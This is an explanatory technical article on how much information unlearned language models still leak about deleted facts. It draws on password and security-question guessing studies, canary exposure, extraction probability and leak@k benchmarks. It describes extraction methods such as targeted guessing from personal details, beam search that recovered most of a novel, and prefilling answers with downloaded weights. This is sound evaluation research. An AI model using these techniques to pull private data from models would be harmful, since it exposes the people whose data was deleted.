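The current edition of NIST's standard SP 800-63B, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025, chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*), requires a service to disable a password after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The service should reset the count when the owner logs in successfully, so a patient attacker may get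 more than 100 guesses in total.

In an offline attack, nobody can refuse the attacker's guesses, because the attacker has a stolen file of hashed passwords and can hash each guess and look for a match. NIST requires services to add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing, so that an attacker has to repeat the work for every account. It also requires a hashing method that makes each guess take a lot of computation. Bonneau doubts that this can protect weak passwords. Even if each guess took a tenth of a second, one processor could try the 2.1 million passwords that open half of all accounts against a single account in two and a half days. A slower hash would delay the legitimate user at every login.

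A deleted fact can fall under both regimes at once, if the attacker questions downloaded weights offline but has to check each answer online.

### Guessing one person's password

The attacks described so far are trawling attacks, in which the attacker tries the same popular passwords on everyone and doesn't care which accounts open. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one person's account and uses what is known about that person to order the guesses. Trying to recover a deleted fact about a named individual is much more like a targeted attack.

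Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted online password guessing*, built seven models of such attacks, called TarGuess, each for an attacker with different information. They tested the models on ten sets of real passwords. When the attacker knew some personal details and one password that the victim used elsewhere, 100 guesses opened the accounts of more than 73 percent of ordinary users and more than 32 percent of security-savvy ones. With personal details such as a name and birthday but no other password, the rate for ordinary users was about 20 percent, according to a summary on the blog Ride the Lightning. That is still well above the rate for trawling. At Yahoo, 1,000 guesses from the best list for English speakers opened 8 percent of their accounts.

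At the time, NIST's guidelines allowed 100 attempts in any 30 days. Lancaster University (2016), one researcher's university, said the results implied a much lower limit, but warned that if a few wrong guesses lock an account, anyone can lock other people out on purpose. The researchers suggested that services also check signals such as the user's location and device. NIST revised part of its draft in response, but 100 remains the upper limit.

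Most later work has studied how people adapt an old password. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, cite estimates that 20 to 59 percent of users reuse a password unchanged and that 21 to 33 percent alter it slightly. Earlier guessing programs could turn "Shark0301" into "shark03" but rarely into "Bear03". Li and Wang's program, KNNGuess, generates a password one character at a time, looking up at each step how other people in its training data changed similar passwords. Given one leaked password, it found a different password of the same person within 100 guesses for 25.4 percent of common users and 10.3 percent of security-savvy ones. These rates are lower than TarGuess's partly because the test left out everyone who had reused a password unchanged and gave the attacker no personal details.

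KNNGuess calculates the probability of a whole password the way a language model calculates the probability of an answer, so using a language model as the guesser is a small step. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) trained open models such as Llama and Mistral further on leaked passwords. Given only personal details, their system found the passwords of 12.5 to 31.6 percent of common users within 100 guesses, depending on the data. That was 15 to 46 percent better than the best earlier method.

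The extra training seems to matter a lot. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave invented personal profiles to three language models that had no such training and asked for likely passwords, and their guesses were poor. All three models were very small, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform now. A language model's general knowledge helps once it has seen real passwords. *PassGPT+* (2026) found that a model with prior training on ordinary text guessed passwords significantly better than one trained on passwords alone.

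Targeted attacks used to take effort for each victim, because somebody had to find details such as a pet's name or a birthday. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that language models could collect such details from social media automatically and use them to rank guesses. An attacker could then target thousands of people at once, which was previously possible only with trawling.

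Partial information about the secret itself also helps an attacker, who might learn a password's length or one of its characters by looking over the victim's shoulder or listening to the keyboard. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) found that knowing the length and a single character roughly doubled the attacker's success. An unlearned model that still reveals the first digit of a deleted phone number could help an attacker in the same way, though a yes-or-no extraction test would record the number as safe.

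### Security questions

Unlike passwords, the answers to security questions are supposed to be facts about a person, such as a city of birth or a father's middle name. People might well ask a developer to delete these facts from a model, so studies of security questions give an idea of how guessable such facts are to an attacker without a model.

The first large estimate used statistics about names. The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) reported on a study by Joseph Bonneau and two colleagues, who took 270 million pairs of first and last names from Facebook. They calculated that an attacker had a one in 80 chance of guessing the answer to common questions, such as a mother's maiden name, within three attempts.

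Five years later, researchers at Google could examine the real answers, hundreds of millions of them. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, reported how often an attacker who tries the most common answers would succeed:

| Question | Users | Guesses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | 24% |
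| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean-speaking | 10 | 43% |

The single guess "pizza" worked for almost a fifth of English speakers. Ten guesses at a password opened 1.8 percent of accounts at Yahoo, so answers to security questions are much weaker secrets than passwords. They were also weaker than the statistics on names had suggested. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, traced much of this additional weakness to users who did not answer truthfully. According to Bursztein and Caron, 37 percent of people gave false answers to make them harder to guess. But many chose the same false answers, so even phone numbers and frequent flyer numbers, which should be unique, were often identical.

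An attacker can learn which answers to try without Google's data. Bonneau and colleagues asked 1,000 people the same questions through a crowdsourcing site, and for the easy questions the replies came close to the true distribution. Public records and social profiles can also show which answers to try. For a well-known person, the attacker may not have to guess at all. In 2008 someone got into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account by answering questions about her date of birth and where she had met her husband.

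Asking two security questions instead of one makes guessing much harder. In one of Bursztein and Caron's comparisons, ten guesses found the city of birth 6.9 percent of the time and the father's middle name 14.6 percent of the time, but found both only 1 percent of the time, about the product of the two rates. But the owners remembered both answers only 59 percent of the time. Google no longer accepts such answers as sufficient proof of ownership, and NIST now forbids services to ask for them when a user chooses a password.

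Lucky guesses at facts such as birthplaces can look like leaks. If an attacker questions an unlearned model about the birthplaces of 100 Korean speakers and finds 39 of them within ten guesses each, guessing the ten largest Korean cities for every person might have found as many.

### From passwords to deleted facts

For deleted facts, too, success within k guesses is a better measure than the average number of guesses, because a few facts that the model has lost completely could dominate the average, as the random strings did in the RockYou passwords.

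Bonneau's method of obtaining probabilities does not carry over to deleted facts. Millions of people choose passwords from the same pool, so he could count how many had chosen each one and work out the best possible order of guesses. A deleted fact, such as a person's phone number, has only one correct answer, and counting other people's numbers gives almost no information about it. The tester must take the order of guesses from the model, or from an attacker who combines the model with outside knowledge. With no perfectly informed attacker to compare with, the result depends on the attack, as it did for the researchers who relied on word lists.

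Results from separate guess lists can still be pooled, as research on targeted password guessing does. TarGuess makes a list for each victim, and the researchers count how many victims' passwords appear among the first 100 guesses. A tester can do the same with deleted facts by finding the position of each true answer on its own list, then plotting the share of answers found within the first k guesses against k.

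However, the facts in one plot should have answer spaces of similar size. There are only eight common blood types, so an attacker with ten guesses always finds the right one, even if the model has forgotten everything. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code succeed one time in a thousand. If a test set had equal numbers of blood types and codes, a model that reveals nothing would show about 50 percent success within ten guesses, and that figure would change with the mix of facts.

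## How much does the model shorten the search?

To interpret a guess number, a tester has to know how many guesses the attacker would have needed without the model. A guess number of 4 means little for a blood type, but for a random four-digit code it is strong evidence that the model still holds the fact.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into a measure called exposure in *The Secret Sharer*, a study of how language models accidentally memorise rare strings such as credit card numbers. Other researchers later used exposure to test unlearning.

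### Planted secrets

The tester starts with a sentence that has a gap in it, such as "The random number is ...", fills the gap with a random value and adds the sentence to the training data. A secret planted this way is called a canary. After training, the tester calculates the probability the model gives to the sentence with each possible value in the gap, and sorts the values from most to least likely. The planted value's rank is its position on this list.

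Let |R| be the number of possible values. Because the tester chose the value at random, an attacker without the model can't do better than chance and needs about |R|/2 guesses on average. An attacker with the model can work down the list, which takes as many guesses as the rank. The model therefore shortens the search by a factor of

(½·|R|) / rank

Taking the logarithm gives log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1 bits. Carlini and colleagues drop the 1 to simplify later calculations, which leaves

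exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

For a four-digit code, exposure is 13.3 bits if the code ranks first, 12.3 if it ranks second and 0 if it ranks last. Exposure falls by one bit each time the guess number doubles. A code in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, which means the model doesn't help, so the model shortens the search by a factor of 2^(exposure − 1). In one experiment, a planted number reached an exposure of 8 after three passes through the training data, which made the search 2⁷, or 128, times shorter than without the model.

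The paper's main example uses a small model trained on five megabytes of financial news, with the sentence "The random number is 281265017" added. The researchers ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by probability, and the planted number came first, which gave it the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit. A yes-or-no extraction test using greedy decoding would still have recorded the number as safe, because the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the planted number starts with 2. An attacker who ranked the candidates would have needed only one guess.

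Ranking every candidate is not always practical. The researchers estimated that scoring all 16-digit credit card numbers would take one graphics processor 4,100 years. They therefore wrote a search that builds numbers digit by digit and always extends the most probable unfinished number. It found a memorised nine-digit number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In tests with about a billion possible values, the search always ranked the planted value first when the exposure was above 33 bits and never did when it was below 31. The researchers estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so these figures can exceed the true maximum of 30 bits. An exposure of 27 bits counted as a failure, even though it puts the secret among roughly the first eight candidates.

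To check that real secrets behave like planted ones, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of employees at Enron, an energy company whose messages an American regulator had published. Some of the emails contained credit card or social security numbers. The search extracted three of the ten secrets tested. The other seven included a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits and a social security number with an exposure of 22. Taken at face value, these exposures correspond to about 150,000 guesses for the card number and 240 for the social security number. The card number takes more guesses despite its higher exposure because there are 10¹⁶ possible card numbers and only 10⁹ possible social security numbers. Exposure is therefore a poor way to compare secrets of different kinds, unless the tester converts it back into guesses. Carlini and colleagues defend this property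 by arguing that revealing one secret out of a vast number of possibilities can do more damage than revealing one out of a few dozen.

The largest test was on Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted sequences of random words into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times each. Those inserted least often left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10 bits, which means that about one in 1,000 alternatives still ranked above the planted words. If three words are unknown and the vocabulary has 20,000 words, there are eight trillion possible combinations, and an attacker following the model's ranking at that exposure would still need about eight billion guesses to reach the right one.

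### What counts as a high exposure?

Testers often rank a planted secret against a sample of similar random strings kept out of the training data, instead of against every possible value. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) worked out the exposures to expect from this method if the model has memorised nothing. Half the secrets would have an exposure above 1, and a quarter above 2. The mean would be about 1.44, higher than the median, because exposure can't fall below 0 but can reach 10 or more when a secret ranks near the top by luck. Jagielski therefore prefers the median.

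His baseline changes the interpretation of a recent experiment. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) studied four small language models for teams that respond to computer security incidents. They planted 20 invented identifiers, such as network addresses and server names, ten times each in records of security scans. They then ranked each one against 100 similar identifiers, such as other addresses on the same network. Ordinary training gave mean exposures of 3.5 to 5.0 bits. A training set-up that updated the weights about an eighth as often lowered the mean to 1.4 and 1.2 bits in two models, and to 2.8 and 3.2 in the other two. With 100 alternatives, the mean exposure by chance is 1.4 bits, so the first two models showed no measurable memorisation, while the other two still did. Kapelinski and Kreutz give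 the chance level as about 1 bit, but that is the exposure of an identifier in the middle of the list, not the mean.

Jagielski also shows how to use exposure for membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular text was in the training data. If the median exposure of the planted secrets is 5 bits, half of them rank in the top 1/32 of the random strings. An attacker who labels everything in that range as training data correctly labels half the secrets and wrongly labels 1/32 of the other strings, so the hit rate is 16 times the false alarm rate.

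Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training record changes the model much, limits this ratio to e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Exposure therefore gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 5 bits gives a lower bound of 2.8 on ε. If the developer promised an ε of 1, either the promise is false or sampling error made the measured exposure too high, and Jagielski advises correcting for that error before deciding which. A tester who planted each secret several times has to divide the bound by the number of repetitions. Exposure can also show that training protects secrets better than its formal guarantee suggests. Carlini and colleagues found that differentially private training cut the exposure of a planted number from 31 bits to about 3, even with so little added noise that the guarantee was meaningless.

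### Planted secrets as a test of deletion

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, used exposure to test whether unlearning had worked. They trained a model on *Alice in Wonderland* after adding many copies of a sentence in which Alice gives her telephone number. After training, the planted number was the model's most likely completion. They then calculated how the weights would have differed if ordinary words had replaced the digits, and adjusted the weights accordingly.

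Before unlearning, the average exposure was between 43 and 109 bits, depending on the length of the number. A five-digit number can't have an exposure above 17 bits, so these figures must come from extrapolation, but the model had clearly memorised the numbers. After unlearning, exposure was below 0.001. Continuing to train the model on a corrected text failed to delete the numbers. The resulting model predicted text very well, but average exposure was still 31 to 57 bits.

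Deleting a planted secret is a meaningful test only if the model had memorised the secret well. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined unlearning benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found that the models had never properly learned many of the invented names and jobs they were later supposed to forget. An unlearning method can therefore score well on such a benchmark without deleting anything.

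How well a model memorises a planted secret also depends on details a tester may overlook, such as when the secret appears in training and how often other secrets appear. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in the fine-tuning examples of several models. In one model, each code appeared eight times. Moving those appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8 bits. In another model, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all planted codes were equally frequent, but 13.3 bits, the maximum, when other codes appeared more often.

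Where the code appeared in the training example had the largest effect. Each example consisted of an input and the reply the model should learn to give. If the code was in both, the model learned to copy it, and when the tester removed the code from the input, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. If the code was only in the reply, the median reached the maximum by the 16th appearance. A method that removes planted codes therefore may not remove a real person's phone number, which may have appeared in many different contexts in the training data. The paper recommends testing several ways of planting a secret.

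### Facts that could be guessed anyway

Some answers to questions about real people are more likely than others. If a model ranks Seoul first among 1,000 Korean towns as a Korean speaker's birthplace, exposure is 10 bits, but the ranking may only reflect that many Koreans come from Seoul.

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) measured memorisation in models that predict where a person will go next. Exposure compares a secret with random alternatives, but a random series of places makes an implausible journey, which a model will rank low even if it has memorised nothing. They therefore compared each person's real movements with plausible alternatives, some taken from people with similar habits and some from the same person on other days. To compare people with different numbers of alternatives, they divided the real journey's rank by the number of alternatives. In some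 settings, up to 85 percent of the journeys in the training data showed strong signs of memorisation by these measures, and an attacker needed fewer attempts to reconstruct the journeys that scored highest.

For a deleted fact, the right baseline is an attacker who knows everything except the deleted data. A reference model can stand in for that attacker.

Reisizadeh and colleagues asked five models the MUSE question about the bus route replacing 666. With greedy decoding, only the original model answered 669. The reference model produced a string of meaningless codes, and the three unlearned models gave irrelevant text, in one case a prayer. But in 64 sampled answers each, all five models, including the reference model, gave 669 at least once.

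An attacker without any model could count upwards from 666 and reach 669 on the third guess. The original model gives the answer on the first guess, so it saves this attacker only two guesses, or 1.6 bits. Exposure calculated against 1,000 equally likely three-digit numbers would be 10 bits, but most of that comes from information already in the question.

The bus question is an extreme case, but MUSE contains other answers that a model can partly guess. When Lee and colleagues asked about the deleted news articles, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100. The reference model scored 33.1, although its underlying model came out before the BBC published the articles. About half of the original model's score therefore did not depend on the deleted articles.

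### Counting the bits that remain

Suppose a deleted fact has 1,000 possible answers. An attacker using the original model finds the true answer on the first guess. With the unlearned model it takes 5 guesses, and with the reference model it takes 40. The information that remains after unlearning is

log₂(guess number with the reference model) − log₂(guess number with the unlearned model)

which is log₂(40/5), or 3 bits. The same formula gives log₂(40/1), or 5.3 bits, for the original model. Unlearning has therefore removed 2.3 of the 5.3 bits that the model had gained from the deleted data, and 3 remain.

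| Model | Guess number | Exposure against 1,000 equally likely answers | Bits gained over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Unlearned | 5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Reference | 40 | 4.6 | 0 |

The unlearned model's ordinary exposure is 7.6 bits. The reference model, which never trained on the fact, has an exposure of 4.6 bits, and subtracting this leaves the same 3 bits. The number of possible answers cancels out in the subtraction, so the tester doesn't have to choose between a list of 1,000 entries and one of 10,000, as long as the extra entries rank below the true answer in both models.

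Subtraction also removes the bias that Jagielski found in average exposures. If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would behave like another reference model. Its guess number would be higher than the reference model's about as often as lower, and the average difference in bits over many facts would be zero. A single fact is weaker evidence, because retraining the reference model with a different random start might move the answer from 40th place to 20th or 80th, which changes the result by one bit in either direction.

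Bits alone don't show whether an attacker can use the remaining information. A drop from 40 guesses to 5 is 3 bits, and so is a drop from 40,000 to 5,000, but an attacker allowed ten guesses benefits only from the first. Testers should therefore report the guess numbers as well.

The reference model may also be too weak a baseline, because an attacker can use other sources. Suppose the fact is a birthplace, and the correct town is eighth on a list ordered by population. An attacker with a census table would then need 8 guesses, compared with 40 using the reference model, so the unlearned model's 5 guesses would save only 0.7 bits. If the tester wants to know what the unlearned model adds to an attacker's knowledge, the fair baseline is the best list the attacker could make without it. The reference model is still the right comparison for measuring how much of the deleted data's influence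 remains in the weights.

Other unlearning tests also use a reference model but do not count guesses. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the TOFU benchmark's statistical test, which checks whether the unlearned model's "truth ratios", TOFU's comparison of true and false answers, differ detectably from the reference model's. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes exposure as a version of this ratio that uses ranks instead of probabilities. Ranks translate directly into guesses. A model can pass TOFU's test because the test found no clear difference over all the questions, even though an attacker could find a few of the answers much sooner with the unlearned model than with the reference model.

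### Answers pushed too far down the list

An unlearned model can also leak the true answer by ranking it far lower than the reference model does. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the unlearned model ranks the true one 998th. The formula gives log₂(40/998), or −4.6 bits, which looks better than perfect deletion. But an attacker who alternates between the top and bottom of the list, working inward, reaches the answer on the sixth guess, compared with the 40th using the reference model. By that count, the unlearned model still leaks log₂(40/6), or 2.7 bits.

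Searching from both ends never takes more than twice as many guesses as starting from the better end, so it adds at most one bit to the attacker's search. Hu and colleagues recovered deleted postcodes in a similar way, by picking the least likely character at each step.

Kwon and colleagues nonetheless treat the bottom of the list as the ideal place for a deleted fact. They rank the true answer among all the values of the same kind in their data and convert its position into a score from 100 for first place to 0 for last. Their data describe 20 invented people, so a list has at most about 20 entries. An attacker who knew that unlearning had pushed every true answer to the bottom would need only one guess per fact. A model that had never trained on the facts would score about 50.

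Warnecke and colleagues also aim for an exposure of zero, and assign zero to a retrained model by design. But a random number that was never in the training data can land anywhere on the list, and its median exposure is 1. An exposure below 0.001 puts the telephone number in the last 0.07 percent of the list. For a five-digit number, an attacker working down the list would need at least about 99,930 guesses, compared with an average of 50,000 for random guessing. They also describe the number as close to the centre of the distribution after unlearning, which is inconsistent with such low exposures, so its real position is uncertain.

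Searching from the bottom works best when all the candidates are equally plausible, as with random codes. The bottom of a list of possible birthplaces is full of implausible places, so an attacker can instead look for candidates that are ranked suspiciously low. If an unlearned model ranks Seoul below hundreds of villages as the birthplace of a Korean speaker, and another public model ranks it first, someone has probably tried to delete Seoul as the answer.

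Even when the answer stays hidden, unusually low probabilities can show that the deleted data was once in the training set. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. They give the example of a patient who has their records removed from a model that diagnoses a disease. Anyone who can tell that the records were in the training data can conclude that the patient probably has the disease.

One test measures how well an attacker can use the probabilities of the least likely tokens to tell deleted news articles from articles that were never in the training data. The score is the chance that the attacker ranks a random deleted article and a random unseen one in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reference model scored 0.47. Gradient ascent with an added objective to preserve other knowledge scored about 0.98, calculated from the published results. Unlearning had made the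 deleted articles so improbable that they were almost as easy to recognise as before, when they were unusually probable.

A model can suppress the deleted text too much and still reveal the facts in it. Lee and colleagues tested negative preference optimization, a gentler variant of gradient ascent. It made the deleted articles nearly as recognisable as gradient ascent did, and the model stopped reproducing their text. Yet the model scored 54.6 out of 100 on questions about the articles, compared with 33.1 for the reference model.

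Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious excessive suppression is. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied image classifiers and divided the unlearned model's chance of recognising slightly altered versions of a deleted image by the retrained model's chance. They regard a ratio above 1 as a privacy risk and a ratio below 1 as more tolerable, since the model has lost the ability to recognise the image. They also aimed for 1 or less because a developer without a retrained model can't calculate the ratio but can still lower the unlearned model's chance. This is reasonable if the only danger is that the model will recognise the image, but it is a poor rule for a phone number or postcode, because an attacker can start with the candidates the model ranks lowest.

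With planted random codes, a tester can check for both kinds of failure without a reference model. If the model holds no information about the codes, their positions should be spread evenly over the list. Out of 200 codes, about two should fall in the top 1 percent and two in the bottom 1 percent. Thirty codes at either end would be a leak. Real facts are not spread evenly like this, so the tester has to compare each answer's position with its position in the reference model and treat a large shift in either direction as a sign that the deletion has left a trace.

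## How often must an unlearned model be asked before it reveals the fact?

An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities has to keep asking until the true answer turns up. The number of queries this takes depends on the chance that the model gives the answer in a single query, which Hayes and colleagues write as p_z. They used p_z to replace the yes-or-no extraction test with a measure of how many queries an attacker needs for a given chance of success.

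### From one query to many

The model withholds the answer in one query with probability 1 − p_z, and in n independent queries with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n queries produce it at least once with a probability of p or more, which means that 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p. Solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the passage that greedy decoding missed by one token, the chance of producing it on each query, p_z, was 16.2 percent. An attacker would need 1/p_z queries on average, or about 6. Four queries give a slightly better than even chance of seeing the passage, and 17 give a 95 percent chance.

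The tester can calculate p_z without sending all these queries by feeding the model the prompt together with the true text and multiplying the probabilities of the true tokens. This takes about as much computation as one query. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed success rates matched the formula. Diffusion language models fill in masked words in a varying order instead of writing from left to right, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapt the shortcut in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* by averaging p_z over several runs.

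Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B correctly continued 1.3 percent of them. With sampling and unlimited queries, it would produce 9.04 percent. It would never produce the rest, because sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

The yes-or-no test can overstate the risk when an attacker makes few queries. An attacker who wants at least an even chance on each email needs more than 17 queries per email before the share of extractable emails reaches the greedy rate of 1.3 percent. For a 99.9 percent chance, the attacker needs more than 169. The yes-or-no test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of queries.

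Meta has built the method into an open-source auditing tool. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) tried the tool on Pythia 12B and the Enron emails. With sampling, 1.4 percent of the emails had a p_z above 50 percent, and 6.8 percent had a p_z above 1 percent. Their extraction rate with greedy decoding was 4.5 percent, whereas Hayes and colleagues had measured 3.07 percent for the same model. Melis and colleagues say they could not reproduce the earlier selection of emails exactly, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

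With enough queries, a model might also produce a text by chance. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails that Pythia had not been trained on. After 500,000 queries, only 0.3 percent of these had a 90 percent chance of having appeared, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. This result is for passages of 50 tokens, and shorter texts are easier to produce by chance. A model that picks four-digit codes at random produces any given code about once in 10,000 queries, so the tester still needs a reference model for short facts.

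### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used p_z to measure how much of a book a model has memorised. They tested 200 books on 14 models. They started a new passage every 10 characters, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. A passage counted as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1 percent, meaning that extracting it would take at most 1,000 queries on average.

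The results varied greatly between books. The table shows how much of two novels Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce in pieces. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Minimum p_z | Average queries per passage, at most | First *Harry Potter* novel | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 43% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10 | 75% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 100 | 91% | 0.38% |

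The same model's extraction rate averaged about 0.6 percent for random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, even though the model had memorised almost all of *1984*.

Prompt length also affects p_z. With 50-token prompts, the researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the model, and with 800-token prompts, nearly 80 percent. A tester who uses one short prompt may therefore conclude that a deleted text is safe when an attacker who knows more of the surrounding text could easily extract it.

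Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone would copy a book this way. The attacker would need half the book for the prompts and up to 1,000 queries for each passage, and couldn't tell which reply was the real text. However, text can also leak when many people each ask once. If a million people send the same prompt, about 1,000 of them will receive a continuation whose p_z is 0.1 percent.

The researchers then recovered nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel without sampling. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which extends several unfinished texts at each step and keeps the most probable ones. The researchers inserted the chapter headings, but otherwise the model soon had only its own output to continue from. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match.

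### Why searching beats sampling

An answer with probability p_z is among the model's top 1/p_z answers, and sampling takes 1/p_z queries on average to produce it. For example, the passage with a p_z of 16.2 percent must rank sixth or higher. Working down the ranking therefore never takes more guesses than sampling takes on average. It can take far fewer, as with Model A's code, because sampling keeps repeating earlier answers.

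Nobody can rank every possible 50-token passage, but beam search comes close for memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any token other than the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would reduce the passage's probability to 1 in 1,024 or less, so a passage with a p_z of 0.1 percent can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine of its 50 steps. A search that stays near the top of the ranking is likely to find it.

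Beam search can find leaks with much less computation than repeated sampling. If a leak has a 1 percent chance per query, a tester needs about 300 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The researchers' version of beam search takes about as much computation as 20 queries. In one test with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it found about 89 percent of the leak probability that 10,000 samples had revealed, while 20 samples found nothing.

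Beam search needs the model's token probabilities. If the host hides these, 1/p_z is a fair measure of the attacker's effort, but it may greatly overestimate that effort if the attacker has downloaded the weights.

The same study found that tests for exact wording miss many leaks. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* reached the 0.1 percent threshold only when the researchers allowed up to five token edits. For 1,289 of these, the probability of the exact wording was zero. In one case the model had a 78 percent chance of reproducing the passage with different spacing around a dash.

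A fact can be worded in even more ways than a memorised passage, and its true p_z is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that reveal it. A tester can't list them all, so the practical method is to sample many replies and judge whether each one reveals the fact.

### Leak@k

Reisizadeh and colleagues based their measure, leak@k, on this method. The tester asks a question k times and scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it reveals. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score:

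leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

If every score is 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k replies reveals the fact. Because replies may repeat, k is the number of queries rather than the number of distinct guesses.

Asking exactly k times and taking the highest score gives the right value on average, but the result is noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate 200 replies per question and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would contain a leak. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

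1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one reply in 200 leaks, a selection of 64 includes it 32 percent of the time. If two leak, at least one is in the selection 54 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the evaluation of one model 25 times, the standard deviation at k = 128 was less than 0.01. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* also uses leak@k, with 200 replies and k = 64.

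The result depends on how the tester scores the replies. When asked what genre the fictional author Carmen Montenegro writes in, a model answered fantasy, but the true answer was historical fiction. The reply still scored 0.8 out of 1 for word overlap because the rest of the sentence matched. For the TOFU benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to check whether a reply implies the true answer.

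The researchers applied leak@k to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 400 TOFU questions on 20 authors the model was meant to forget. GradDiff is gradient ascent with an added objective to preserve other knowledge, and NPO is negative preference optimization. BLUR-NPO ranks the forgetting and preserving objectives instead of adding them together. LoUK adjusts relatively few parameters. RULE-GradDiff is the researchers' own method. The table gives leak@k with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1.

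| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

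These figures depend on the sampling settings. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, leakage barely rose with more queries. On TOFU, raising the temperature alone made little difference, but raising top-p to 1 exposed many more answers, because a low top-p excludes unlikely tokens from sampling. A host can reduce leaks by lowering top-p, but this does not affect copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

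Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked at how an unlearned model reveals a suppressed answer, using the £45.50 price of a driving test in Northern Ireland from the MUSE news articles. Two of 500 sampled replies contained the price. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of about 18 percent, but by the last digit the probability of the correct token was about 86 percent. Unlearning had mostly made the start of the answer less likely. An attacker who can write the first characters of the reply, which is easy with downloaded weights, could try each possible first digit and let the model complete the price.

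### What a model that never saw the facts can guess

The retrained model was never trained on TOFU's invented authors, yet it produced 62 percent of the answers within 128 queries. Some answers are easy to guess. For example, one question is about an author's gender identity, and any reply that places the author in the LGBTQ+ community counts as a leak.

Scoring errors may also contribute. Because only the highest score counts, even a low error rate can dominate the result. If the scoring model wrongly accepted one reply in 100, and these errors were independent, 72 percent of the questions would have at least one false leak within 128 queries.

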